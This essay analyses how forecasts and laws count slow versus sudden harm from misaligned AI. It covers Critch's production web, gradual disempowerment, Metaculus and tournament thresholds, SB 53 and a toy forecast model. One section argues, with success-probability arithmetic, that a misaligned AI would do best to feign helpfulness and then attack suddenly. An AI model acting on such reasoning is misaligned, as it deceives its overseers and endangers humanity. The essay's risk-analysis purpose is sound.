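Kasirzadeh treats the paperclip story as a typical case of what she calls decisive risk, in which catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event. In the story, more computers make the AI more capable, which helps it get still more computers, and nothing limits this growth the way a shortage of prey limits predators. She quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines a catastrophe as "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events". Read strictly, that definition excludes gradual harm, as a ten-year limit does, although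 the moment when recovery became impossible might still qualify.

### The production web

The closest published parallel to habitat loss is a story in AI researcher Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In the story, companies adopt software that manages their staff and recommends business decisions. Those that automate least fall behind, so nearly all automate. The most automated companies, in fields such as construction, materials and utilities, trade with one another until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Within a few years, software and robots replace most of their workers, who receive generous retirement packages. Each company aims roughly to maximise production, but its true objectives are a large, opaque set of numbers that engineers tuned years earlier.

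Goods become so cheap that nobody can make a legal case that the companies are doing harm. By the time people are sure that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, their facilities are well defended and people rely on them for basic needs. The companies have less and less reason to please anyone. They gradually use up or destroy resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, until nobody can survive.

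This last stage is full displacement, since people lose what they live on to another user that does not want them dead. The earlier stages differ from the forest case because people in the story enjoy years of plenty first, and birds get no such gain before a farmer clears their trees. A peak-to-trough measure of income would show a boom throughout the period when the companies became impossible to stop.

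Critch also tells versions in which engineers lose their jobs before managers, or banks automate to keep up with the new companies, and all of them end the same way. He concludes that competitive pressure drives the outcome no matter which people or machines carry out each step, so correcting or shutting down one company would not prevent it.

Critics have asked why a company under its shareholders' control would ruin the land those shareholders live on. Such a company could automate fully, join the same network and produce just as efficiently, while its owners still decided where the output went. The story therefore needs two causes. Competition explains why companies automate, but only misaligned objectives explain why they then destroy farmland. If the companies' objectives were sound, competition could still produce pollution and inequality, as it does now, but the destruction of farmland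 would need another explanation.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues offer such an explanation in *Position* (2025), a machine-learning conference paper. They use the term gradual disempowerment for the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them. They argue that these institutions serve people tolerably well both because people steer them openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because the institutions need people's labour and thought and so can't neglect them too badly.

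If AI does the work better and more cheaply, states and companies no longer need people to do it. A state funded by taxes on AI profits, for example, loses little by ignoring its citizens. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more people. Eventually, people may be unable to get enough resources to survive. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that liberal democracy is a historical "aberration" that arose because states needed educated, free citizens to compete with other states.

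Working horses are a better parallel here than forest birds because their numbers fell when people stopped needing their work. The United States had roughly 25 million horses and mules around 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. Owners slaughtered many of them, but they also stopped breeding replacements. The comparison is imperfect because horses never owned property or voted, and the dispute is over how well those rights would protect people.

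*Position* describes a loss of influence rather than deaths. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out that people might remain numerous and prosperous while permanently losing any say over the direction of civilisation. It counts this loss as existential only if people also permanently lose every realistic means of regaining their influence. Dependence on AI does not by itself meet that condition. People already depend on electricity grids that few understand, but they can still vote to change how companies run them.

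Whether gradual disempowerment involves misaligned AI is disputed. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a sympathetic critique, accepts that people could lose power without any AI seeking it, but argues that these paths still rely on misaligned AI and are much less worrying than AI that does seek power. Defenders reply that it depends on what "aligned" means. If it means doing what the developer wants, people could lose their influence even if every AI were aligned, because developers, companies and governments compete with one another. Disempowerment does imply misalignment if "aligned" means bringing about what humanity as a whole would want. The fifth premise uses the narrower sense of misalignment, in which an AI has goals its makers never intended. Gradual disempowerment supports that premise only in part, because although it is evidence that AI could do slow harm, much of the harm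 could come from systems working as intended.

The early stages of harm from a misaligned AI may be hard to recognise. *Who's in Charge* (2026), a study of how people use language models, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI. If those teams outperform people working alone, but their output reflects human values less faithfully, important work could gradually move away from what people want even though a human approved every piece.

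### Small harms before a sudden collapse

Kasirzadeh proposes the accumulative hypothesis, in which small disruptions build up and weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. In her example, set in 2040, AI-generated falsehoods have made public debate nearly impossible, household devices have become tools for attacking power grids, surveillance has worn away trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Blackouts lead to market crashes and riots, governments are too distracted to co-operate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

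In this scenario society weakens slowly, but most of the deaths follow the cyberattack. A dataset could record the collapse as a disaster or a war, with a start date and a death toll. Event-based statistics would still forecast it poorly, because the chance that a shock causes a collapse rises over time. Suppose a major attack comes once a decade, and the chance that society fails to recover is 1 per cent for the first attack and doubles with each one after that. After 40 years, there is an 86 per cent chance that the record will show four attacks and four recoveries. The fifth attack then has a 16 per cent chance of ending in collapse. To forecast this kind of collapse, a forecaster would need to model the changing hazard rate, rather than measure a trajectory as they would for a steady displacement.

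Writers often conflate gradual disempowerment with a gradual build-up to a critical event that triggers a catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) has a single category for "gradual or accumulative" loss of control and defines it by such an event, but the pathway it describes doesn't include one. In that pathway, AI spreads through the economy and displaces workers until they can't afford to live, which is much closer to gradual disempowerment.

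Kasirzadeh anticipates the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and cites how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. That is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but it does not show that it would be permanent. Most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years.

The most recent work, *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026), uses the term for more modest harm that develops through repeated use of AI. For example, an assistant might keep confirming a user's suspicion that nobody can be trusted. Each reply may be acceptable, but together they make other views harder to consider. Li, Jiang and Liu's "Trajectory Neglect Thesis" is that people underestimate this kind of harm because they focus on vivid catastrophes and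 identifiable incidents. They draw on social media research, including a finding that users who received positive feedback for expressing moral outrage later expressed more of it.

The same research found that social media use was associated with better well-being for some adolescents and worse for others, and studies of AI companions report short-term reductions in loneliness. Li and colleagues present their comparison as a guide to what researchers should measure, and do not assume that repeated use is harmful. Their thesis supports the claim that safety tests can miss a slow harm, but it does not address whether an AI would ever take people's land.

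### The case for a sudden attack

A capable AI whose goals conflict with human survival would have good reason to appear helpful until it could win, and then act all at once. Taking land gradually and in plain view would give people time to understand the danger and organise against it. If the AI could think and decide much faster than governments, spreading its actions over decades would also waste that advantage.

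Arithmetic supports this. Suppose people have a 5 per cent chance each year of stopping an AI that openly takes over their resources. A takeover that needs 30 years then has a 0.95^30, or about 21 per cent, chance of succeeding. An AI with a 50 per cent chance of winning a surprise attack would do better to attack, unless it could complete the open takeover within about 13 years. European colonisation of the Americas lasted for centuries, but its decisive episodes were often short. Hernán Cortés took the Aztec capital a little over two years after he landed in Mexico.

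Farmers can clear forest slowly because the birds living there can't organise against them. An AI could displace people as gradually only if it expanded slowly and was so much stronger than people that it didn't need to surprise them. This could happen, for example, if the AI's plans depended on mines and factories that take years to build, but it requires more specific conditions than the comparison with habitat loss suggests.

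People would probably also resist. Governments spent heavily on security after the attacks of 11 September 2001, although many had paid little attention to the threat before. Public distrust of AI is already widespread. If AI systems were visibly accumulating money and land, other developers could train competing systems that kept nothing for themselves, states could tax the profits, and citizens could own shares in the companies. It is hard to believe that no government would act while industry made the planet uninhabitable. Slow harm would give these responses more time to work.

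*Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues, observes that gradual scenarios tend to assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The assumption matters more the longer a scenario lasts. If a takeover requires 50 years of progress, a war, recession, change of government or deliberate restriction might interrupt that progress.

### Competition, dependence and irreversibility

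Defenders of the gradual scenarios reply first that nobody has to plan them. The case for a sudden attack assumes one AI that chooses a strategy, but Critch thinks it more plausible that many AI-run organisations would trade and compete with one another. None of them could decide for the rest to wait and then strike. People would also struggle to coordinate resistance. In one of Critch's scenarios, countries with loose rules attract the automated companies and their economies boom, while stricter countries either relax their rules or lose importance. The blogger thezvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, adds that anyone who doubts that countries could agree to pause AI development should doubt even more that they could agree not to use AI.

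This reply is strong when the benefits of cheating are large and immediate, but it is not conclusive. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, although companies were making money from them. Substitutes turned out to be affordable, but a country that gave up advanced AI might have to accept a lasting economic and military disadvantage, which would make an agreement much harder to keep.

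Dependence weakens resistance in a different way, because the threat damages people's ability to respond to it. Organised crime can take over a city this way, by intimidating witnesses and bribing the police until nobody is left to enforce the law. In Critch's version with automated banks, some people ask their governments to shut the companies down, but the governments do nothing because they would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who relies on them to survive. Earlier in the process, dependence may feel like an improvement, since people can do more with AI than without it. The three reasons Li and colleagues give for why slow harm is hard to see also apply here. The harm has no striking moment, its causes are hard to separate from other changes, and researchers have to choose a baseline and a duration before they can measure it.

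The most important reply for forecasting is that people may lose the ability to change course long before many of them die. thezvi quotes the researcher known as Davidad, who expected human extinction to be 10 to 20 years away because robotics is difficult, but thought that an irrecoverable loss of control might come within 1 to 5 years. Those figures imply a gap of 5 to 19 years between losing control and extinction. Both ranges are personal judgements, and nobody has a reliable way to tell when control has been lost for good, because an institution may look capable of acting until it tries.

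These replies support the gradual disempowerment account much better than the account in which a single powerful AI takes resources out of indifference to people. A single AI could still prefer a sudden attack, and it would not need anyone else to agree. Gradual disempowerment therefore holds up better against the objections, although it resembles habitat loss less closely. Competition also weakens the case that the harm would be slow, since Critch notes that it favours the organisations that produce things fastest.

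### How slow is "gradual"?

thezvi warns that "gradual" here means gradual compared with an overnight takeover, and reports an estimate by the writer Benjamin Todd that the process might take 5 to 10 years. Harm spread evenly over ten years would put half the total in any five of them. If the harm grows as it goes on, even more of it falls near the end.

Suppose that the area an AI takes doubles every T years until none is left, and that harm is proportional to area. Five years before the end, the AI holds 2^(−5/T) of the total, so the last five years contain

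1 − 2^(−5/T)

of all the harm. With a doubling time of 1 year, that is 97 per cent. With 25 years, it is 13 per cent. The share exceeds 10 per cent whenever T is less than about 33 years, which corresponds to growth of just over 2 per cent a year. The world economy has been growing at roughly 3 per cent. An AI that expanded no faster than that would still do about 14 per cent of the harm in the last five years.

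This is a demanding test for "gradual". Half the harm always falls within the last doubling time, so if the doubling time is under five years, most of the harm falls in a single five-year period and the process counts as an event. If the doubling time is between 5 and 33 years, the harm is gradual but still fast enough to cross a threshold of 10 per cent in five years. The harm is gradual and stays below that threshold only if the doubling time is longer than 33 years.

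Critch's fastest version has the same cause as the slow versions and the same indifference to people, but the harm comes much faster. In it, AI-run organisations cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more every day. If each factory covered a hectare and never ran out of materials, a single one would multiply to cover all the land on Earth in about 13 days. Critch allows months for the process, and in his story the factories do run out of resources, but no reasonable adjustment would make the harm slow.

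The result depends on growth continuing at full speed until no land is left. If growth slows as land runs out, following an S-shaped (logistic) curve, the harm is more spread out over time. The table compares the worst five years in each case.

| Doubling time at the start | Doubling until none is left | Levelling off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 97 per cent | 70 per cent |
| 5 years | 50 per cent | 17 per cent |
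| 10 years | 29 per cent | 9 per cent |
| 25 years | 13 per cent | 3 per cent |

If the growth levels off, the harm has to double in less than about 9 years, instead of 33, for any five-year period to contain 10 per cent of the total.

Harm may also not be proportional to the area an AI has taken. If people could live on a tenth of the land, they might suffer little until the AI had taken the other nine-tenths. With a doubling time of 25 years, it would take the remaining tenth in under four years, so a century of slow expansion would end in a sudden disaster. A loss of births, by contrast, would reduce the population slowly. About 0.8 per cent of people die each year, so if all births stopped tomorrow and everyone lived a normal lifespan, the population would shrink by only about 4 per cent in five years. Later losses would be larger, but no year has produced many more than 145 million births,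 so even the largest five-year age group could account for only about 9 per cent of today's population. Humanity could therefore die out without losing 10 per cent of its original population in any five-year period.

A rule that counts losses over five years would therefore catch many of the scenarios that supposedly escape such a rule, as long as the losses are deaths and the AI takes resources at an accelerating rate. But the rule only helps once the harm is under way, and forecasters still can't use past wars to estimate how likely that harm is to start.

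### When the warning comes too late

Suppose governments decide to act as soon as people have lost 10 per cent of the original total within any five-year period. If the area taken keeps doubling until none is left, and harm is proportional to the area taken, that threshold is reached at the following points.

| Doubling time | Already lost when the warning comes | Years left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 per cent | 3.3 |
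| 5 years | 20 per cent | 11.6 |
| 10 years | 34 per cent | 15.5 |
| 25 years | 77 per cent | 9.3 |

Fast growth leaves hardly any time after the warning, and slow growth delays the warning until most of the harm has happened. At most about 16 years remain after the warning, whatever the doubling time, and no warning comes if the doubling time is longer than 33 years.

Governments would get earlier warning if they compared each five-year loss with what people still had at the start of those five years. With a 25-year doubling time, the warning would come 28 years before the end, when 46 per cent of the land was already gone. Governments could also track the total area taken. At the same doubling time, an AI would hold 1 per cent of the land 166 years before the end, but with a doubling time of one year it would reach 1 per cent less than seven years before the end.

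Even an early warning is useful only if people can still act on it. A species with an extinction debt can still be common when its extinction is already inevitable, and people in the production web are richer than ever when they lose the power to shut it down. If they lose that power 5 to 19 years before extinction, as Davidad's figures imply, most of the warnings in the table could come too late. The useful signs would be earlier changes other than deaths, such as a fall in the share of essential production that people could keep running without the AI systems.

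## What existing forecasts of AI catastrophe count

The threshold of a 10 per cent loss within five years comes from Ragnarök, a series of forecasting questions about threats to humanity on Metaculus. Metaculus is a website that collects and combines people's probabilities for future events, and its users have been answering the series since 2018. The series defines a catastrophe as a fall in the human population of at least 10 per cent in any period of five years or less. Near extinction requires such a catastrophe and also a fall of at least 95 per cent within 25 years. Several later forecasts of AI risk use similar thresholds, which readers need to know to interpret the probabilities.

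### Ten per cent in five years

*By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (Tamay, 2018) covers a fall of that size within five years, from any cause. In August 2025 the combined forecast of 398 people was 35 per cent. A population that shrank by 2 per cent a year would lose 77 per cent of its people between 2027 and 2100 but would never qualify, because it would lose only 9.6 per cent in any five years. At 2.1 per cent a year it would qualify after the first five years. The threshold for near extinction is much harder for slow harm to reach, because it requires an average fall of about 11 per cent a year for 25 years.

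The rule suits gradual harm in one respect, because it measures population, so births that do not happen count as much as deaths. Still, if all births stopped, the population would first fall by 10 per cent within five years some four or five decades after the last birth, since people over 45 now die at a rate of roughly 2 per cent a year.

Metaculus also combines answers by giving more weight to users with better track records. In September 2023 these weighted forecasts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 6.16 per cent and of near extinction from AI at 3.39 per cent. For nuclear war the figures were 2.86 and 0.06 per cent. These figures imply that 55 per cent of AI catastrophes would end in near extinction, compared with 2 per cent of nuclear ones. A war-like tail with an exceedance exponent of 0.6 would give 26 per cent for any cause, so the forecasters were evidently not using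 a single curve for both. The forecasts were also not very consistent with later answers to a separate question in the series, which in August 2025 gave a 22 per cent chance, rather than 55, that an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95 per cent of people. However, different users answered that question, and Metaculus may have combined their answers differently.

Nobody can collect points if humanity dies out, so some users have joked that the best strategy is to give extinction the lowest possible probability. Few users can expect to collect points in 2100 anyway, so careless forecasts are probably a bigger problem than strategic ones.

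### The 2022 tournament

The best-known forecasts with a five-year limit come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, who had a record of accurate short-range forecasts, and 89 experts on various threats. They worked through four stages, first alone and then in teams, and the organisers rewarded both accuracy and good written arguments.

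Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the median superforecaster gave a 2.13 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, while the median among 30 AI experts was 12 per cent. For extinction, which the tournament defined as a population below 5,000, the medians were 0.38 per cent for superforecasters and 3 per cent for experts. Participants made their last changes to their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

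The tournament used the same percentage and time limit as Metaculus but counted deaths. A catastrophe meant that more than 10 per cent of humans died within five years, which excludes a decline caused by fewer births, however fast. But fast harm meets the tournament's definition more easily. Births add about 1.6 per cent to world population each year, and ordinary deaths remove about 0.8 per cent. If an AI killed a further 10 per cent over five years while births continued as usual, this would be a catastrophe in the tournament but not on Metaculus, because the population would fall by only about 6 per cent.

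The extinction question set a deadline rather than a minimum rate of decline, but the deadline has much the same effect. To go from 8 billion people in 2022 to fewer than 5,000 by 2100, the population would have to fall by an average of 17 per cent a year. Even if no child had been born after 2022, hundreds of millions of old people would still be alive in 2100.

Both questions allowed for side-effect harm. Some teams argued that an AI might pursue its goal so hard that it used up resources people need, or might cool the planet to suit its own machines. Others replied that an AI could look for resources in space, or that it would have little reason to go to the great effort of killing millions of people in remote places. The point about remote places is a good argument against extinction by 2100, but a weaker one against displacement, because people who lose their farmland or water can die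 out without anyone seeking them out. However persuasive a team found these arguments, its catastrophe forecast could include side-effect harm only in scenarios where it would kill a tenth of humanity within five years.

The organisers recognised this problem for climate change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists climate change among the tournament's topics, but participants received no question about a climate catastrophe. Experts had advised the organisers that the effects would be too slow to meet the five-year threshold and might also be indirect. They also thought extinction from climate change extremely unlikely, so speed was not the only reason for omitting the question. Metaculus did ask about a climate catastrophe, and its weighted forecast in September 2023 was 0.00 per cent. That forecast does not measure how many people climate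 change will kill over a century. Omitting the question was better than publishing such a forecast, because readers can see that something is missing. Readers of the tournament's AI figures cannot see a similar gap, although a participant who expected only slow harm from AI would have had to answer close to zero.

There is also little reason to think the scoring corrected for this. Nobody could check a forecast for 2100, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the other superforecasters and experts would say. This did not penalise errors that everyone shared. The fifth of superforecasters who predicted others' answers best gave a 1.82 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and the best fifth of AI experts, only five people, gave 3 per cent. Hadshar suggests that people who are good at predicting others' answers may also be more accurate, which would favour the lower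 figures, but notes that the evidence covers only short-range forecasts.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion barely changed either side's views. They suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and did so more as the prospect of embarrassment receded. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that both groups did about equally well on near-term questions that have since resolved, so that record does not favour either group's estimate for 2100.

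### A thousand years and a wider set of harms

A smaller follow-up, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, gives the best evidence of how much the wording matters. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The 11 "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were all experts suggested by the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by the effective altruism community. After eight weeks of reading and argument, the skeptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's was 20 per cent.

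The definition of existential catastrophe had no five-year rule, but it required humanity either to go extinct or to collapse and stay collapsed for at least a million years. The collapse had to begin before 2100 and leave fewer than 1 million people or less than $1 trillion of yearly economic output. A population shrinking by 2 per cent a year would take about 445 years to fall from 8 billion to 1 million. The output test is even less suited to displacement, because an economy that AI runs for its own purposes could produce far more than today's roughly $100 trillion a year while people starved. The definition also would not cover gradual disempowerment that left a few million people alive with no influence over anything.

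Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider set of outcomes over the next 1,000 years: extinction through AI, whether by intent, accident or misuse; a halving of the population because of misalignment; and a fall in human well-being to below 4 out of 10 because of misalignment, accidents or misuse. The report's summary gives no separate time limit for the halving, so a decline of 2 per cent a year would qualify after 35 years if misalignment caused it. The median skeptic gave the whole set a 30 per cent chance, and the median concerned participant 40 per cent.

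The gap between the groups thus shrinks from a factor of more than 160 to a factor of 1.3. The period and the set of outcomes changed together, so the smaller gap does not establish that the skeptics expect slow harm from AI that the usual questions leave out. Some of the wider outcomes could also be fast. For example, a war with AI weapons that killed everyone in a week in the year 2600 would count towards the 30 per cent.

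The longer period alone cannot explain the change, because at a constant yearly rate a risk of 0.12 per cent over 77 years grows to only about 1.5 per cent over 1,000 years. To reach 30 per cent, the skeptics must expect the yearly risk to rise after 2100, or think the milder outcomes much more likely than extinction, or both. The two headline figures are not enough to tell which.

The 2022 tournament offers a rough way to do so, because some of its questions differed in only one respect. The last two rows of the table come from a post-tournament survey that asked participants to assume artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070, meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour or have an equally large effect on the world.

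| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38 per cent | 3 per cent | 7.9 |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13 per cent | 12 per cent | 5.6 |
| Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1 per cent | 6 per cent | 6.0 |
| Extinction by 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3 per cent | 7 per cent | 2.3 |

Extending the deadline by a century narrows the gap much more than lowering the threshold from extinction to a 10 per cent toll. This suggests that the two sides disagree more about when AI will do great harm than about how bad it will be. Rosenberg and colleagues found a similar pattern: their concerned group placed most of its probability before 2100, while their skeptics spread theirs across the millennium. The comparison is fragile because only 23 AI experts answered the last two questions, and rounding could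 change the ratios considerably. A 10 per cent toll in five years is also still a fast harm, so the table provides no direct evidence of how forecasters would answer if slow harm counted.

### When AI displaces people

Another question in the follow-up comes closer to gradual disempowerment. Rosenberg and colleagues asked when, if ever, participants expected AI to displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450.

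"Displaced" here means losing power, not living space, and some participants would not necessarily have seen the change as bad. The answers also don't show how fast the change would happen, so someone who answers 2450 may expect four centuries of slow decline or a sudden change in 2449. The skeptics chose their date while also giving a 90 per cent chance that AI would surpass human thinking in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100. They therefore seem to expect people to stay in charge for centuries alongside AI that outperforms them at most mental work. Some argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do great damage, or that many tasks would still require people. The Forecasting Research Institute lists the long gap between the two dates among the questions that need more research. It may be the most important of these questions for gradual disempowerment,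 because the argument for that kind of harm is that people lose influence once institutions no longer need their work.

The two groups also started from different assumptions, neither of which settles the question of slow harm. The skeptics tended to think the world usually changes slowly, which counts against rapid extinction but not against slow displacement. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, such as large mammals on most continents. Those extinctions took thousands of years in total, so they are better evidence that such a loss can happen than that it would happen by 2100.

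Rosenberg and colleagues also calculated how much the answers to various short-term questions would narrow the disagreement about existential catastrophe. For the typical pair of opponents, learning whether evaluators have found by 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown would remove an expected 5 per cent or so of the disagreement. The expected narrowing comes from the case where evaluators find no such evidence and the concerned participant worries less. If they did find it, the pair would disagree more. A question about short-term changes in economic output would remove less than 0.1 per cent. Economic measures could still be useful for tracking displacement, because the calculation concerns extinction or collapse by 2100. The same participants might have ranked the questions differently if the outcome had been a loss of human influence.

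### Counting intangible harm

A survey of 272 AI experts, summarized in *Prioritizing risks from AI*, defined a catastrophic outcome as more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or "civilizational-scale intangible impacts". A permanent loss of political influence could meet the last condition even if nobody died. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that the experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. The risks they considered include overreliance on AI and AI systems that pursue unintended goals, as well as fraud and weapons.

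These figures are much higher than the 0.35 per cent chance that the tournament's AI experts gave a catastrophe by 2030, but the two surveys cover very different levels of harm. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, or 800 times the one-million-death threshold, and $100 billion is roughly 0.1 per cent of a year's world output. Widespread fraud could pass the financial threshold without killing anyone.

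The definition also combines three kinds of harm in one probability. If one expert expects large financial losses and another expects people to lose control of their institutions, both can answer 10 per cent, and readers cannot tell the two answers apart. The five-year horizon is also poorly suited to slow harm, because a process that began now might not reach a civilisational scale for decades. The survey is therefore evidence that experts take a broad range of AI harms seriously, but it does not estimate gradual displacement.

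### Single incidents in law

Lawmakers have set much lower thresholds than forecasters, but the best-known recent statute, California's SB 53, counts harm one incident at a time. It became law on 29 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and places duties on companies that develop the most advanced AI models. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise "from a single incident" in which the model does one of several listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a chemical weapon.

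The threshold of fifty people is about one sixteen-millionth of a tenth of humanity, so slow harm would easily be large enough to meet it. But the harm must come from a single incident. If a model contributed to 10,000 separate incidents that each killed 40 people, 400,000 people would die and no incident would pass the threshold. Lost wages would probably not count as property damage, however many people lost their jobs. The definition sets no maximum length for an incident, so a lawyer could argue that a model's harmful operation over many months was a single incident. That argument might cover slow harm by one model, but it would hardly cover the combined effect of many companies that each replace a few more workers every year.

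There are good reasons for the rule. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* explains that developers must report a critical safety incident to California's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses imminent danger, and face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company can't meet a 15-day deadline for a harm that has no clear beginning, and a court would struggle to divide the blame among thousands of contributors. Laws on employment, competition and pollution are better suited to such harms. Wharton adds that California's technology department may recommend changes to key definitions, so the state could revise the wording without replacing the whole law.

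Federal language is looser. A 2022 act of Congress required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk over the next 30 years. RAND (2024), which published the assessment, introduces these as risks from "incidents" serious enough to harm or set back civilisation worldwide, and specifies no toll or duration in that description. *Extinction of the human species*, a research review, notes that global catastrophic risk has no single crisp definition and generally refers to "events or outcomes". An outcome can be the end of a slow process, so that phrase covers displacement more clearly than "incidents" does.

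The choice of word will also affect later statistics. As companies report under SB 53, California will build up a list of AI incidents with dates and causes. Researchers who obtain the list can then estimate how often incidents occur and perhaps fit a curve to their sizes, which would help them forecast cyberattacks or escapes from human control. But safer models could make reported incidents rarer every year while people's share of income and political influence continued to fall.

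## How a forecast can represent gradual displacement

A forecaster can include both sudden and slow harm by estimating them separately and adding the results. The event estimate needs an arrival rate and a tail. The displacement estimate needs the chance that a decline starts, a hazard rate for when it starts, a spread of possible speeds, and the chance over time that people reverse it. The following example estimates the expected loss of world population over 50 years. All its inputs are illustrative, and only the event inputs, which come from Steinhardt's historical rates, are based on data.

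### The event part

Steinhardt's rates are 2 per cent a year for catastrophes that kill at least 1 per cent of humanity and 0.2 per cent a year for those that kill at least 10 per cent. If r is the toll as a share of humanity, both figures fit a rule in which tolls of at least r arrive at a yearly rate of

0.0002/r

To find the expected loss, the forecaster multiplies each toll by how often tolls of about that size occur, which is 0.0002/r², and adds up the products for all tolls from 1 to 100 per cent. The result is

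∫ r × (0.0002/r²) dr = 0.0002 × ln(100) ≈ 0.0009

or about 0.09 per cent of humanity a year. Over 50 years that comes to 4.6 per cent.

This average covers very different futures. The rule implies an average of one catastrophe every 50 years, so there is a 37 per cent chance of none in that time. Half of the expected loss comes from tolls above 10 per cent, although under the same rule only one or two of Steinhardt's 17 strict catastrophes would have been that large. With an exceedance exponent of 0.6 instead of 1, the expected loss would be 8 per cent. The rule also gives a rate of 0.02 per cent a year for tolls larger than the whole population. Counting those as extinctions would add one percentage point to the expected loss over 50 years.

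A sudden AI catastrophe would belong in this part too. The historical rates don't include one, so the forecaster would have to add a separate rate for it.

### The displacement part

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that displacement starts now and shrinks the population by 2 per cent a year for 50 years. The expected loss is

p × (1 − (1 − s)^n)

where p is the chance that the process starts, s is the share of the population lost each year, and n is the number of years it runs before the forecast ends. Here it is 0.05 × 0.64, or 3.2 per cent, which brings the total for both parts to about 7.8 per cent. Adding them assumes that neither affects the other. If displacement also made wars more likely, the forecaster would have to simulate the two together.

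Displacement contributes less than events to the expected loss, but more to the chance of losing most of humanity. Under the event rule, a single catastrophe has about a 2 per cent chance of killing at least half of humanity within 50 years, while the chance of a slow decline that reduces the population by more than half is 5 per cent. A question about losses of 10 per cent within five years would misrepresent this forecast. Events would contribute up to 9.5 percentage points to the answer, but displacement would contribute nothing, because a decline of 2 per cent a year falls just short of that threshold.

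The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Expected loss from displacement over 50 years |
|---|---|
| None | 3.2 per cent |
| Chance of starting: 1 per cent | 0.6 per cent |
| Chance of starting: 20 per cent | 12.7 per cent |
| Speed: 0.5 per cent a year | 1.1 per cent |
| Speed: 10 per cent a year | 5.0 per cent |
| Start equally likely at any time in the 50 years | 1.9 per cent |
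| 5 per cent chance each year that people stop the decline | 1.4 per cent |
| The same chance, but only for the first 15 years | 1.8 per cent |

The expected loss is proportional to the chance that the process starts. Over 50 years, it depends less on the speed of the decline. Declines of 0.5, 2 and 10 per cent a year remove 22, 64 and 99.5 per cent of the population in that time, so a twentyfold difference in speed changes the loss less than fivefold. Speed matters much more in a ten-year forecast, where the same rates remove 5, 18 and 65 per cent, and the fastest decline causes 13 times as much loss as the slowest.

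A forecaster who is unsure of the speed should average the losses instead of the speeds. If the three speeds are equally likely, the average loss over 50 years is 62 per cent. Using their average speed, about 4.2 per cent a year, would give a loss of 88 per cent.

A hazard rate of about 0.1 per cent a year gives the same 5 per cent chance of a start within 50 years, but declines that start in that period then begin, on average, about halfway through it. This lowers the expected loss to 1.9 per cent, mainly because more of the harm falls after the forecast ends. People often make mistakes when converting yearly chances into long-run ones. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a 1 per cent yearly chance of nuclear war, which compounds to 63.4 per cent over a century if the years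 are independent. Adding the yearly chances gives 100 per cent instead, and averaging them gives 1 per cent.

The chance of stopping a decline matters most in the long run. If people have a 5 per cent chance of stopping it each year, they do so after about 20 years on average. If they lose that ability after 15 years, 46 per cent of declines never stop. The average loss once a decline has started is similar under both assumptions over 50 years, but after 200 years it is about 28 per cent if people keep the ability to stop the decline and 52 per cent if they lose it.

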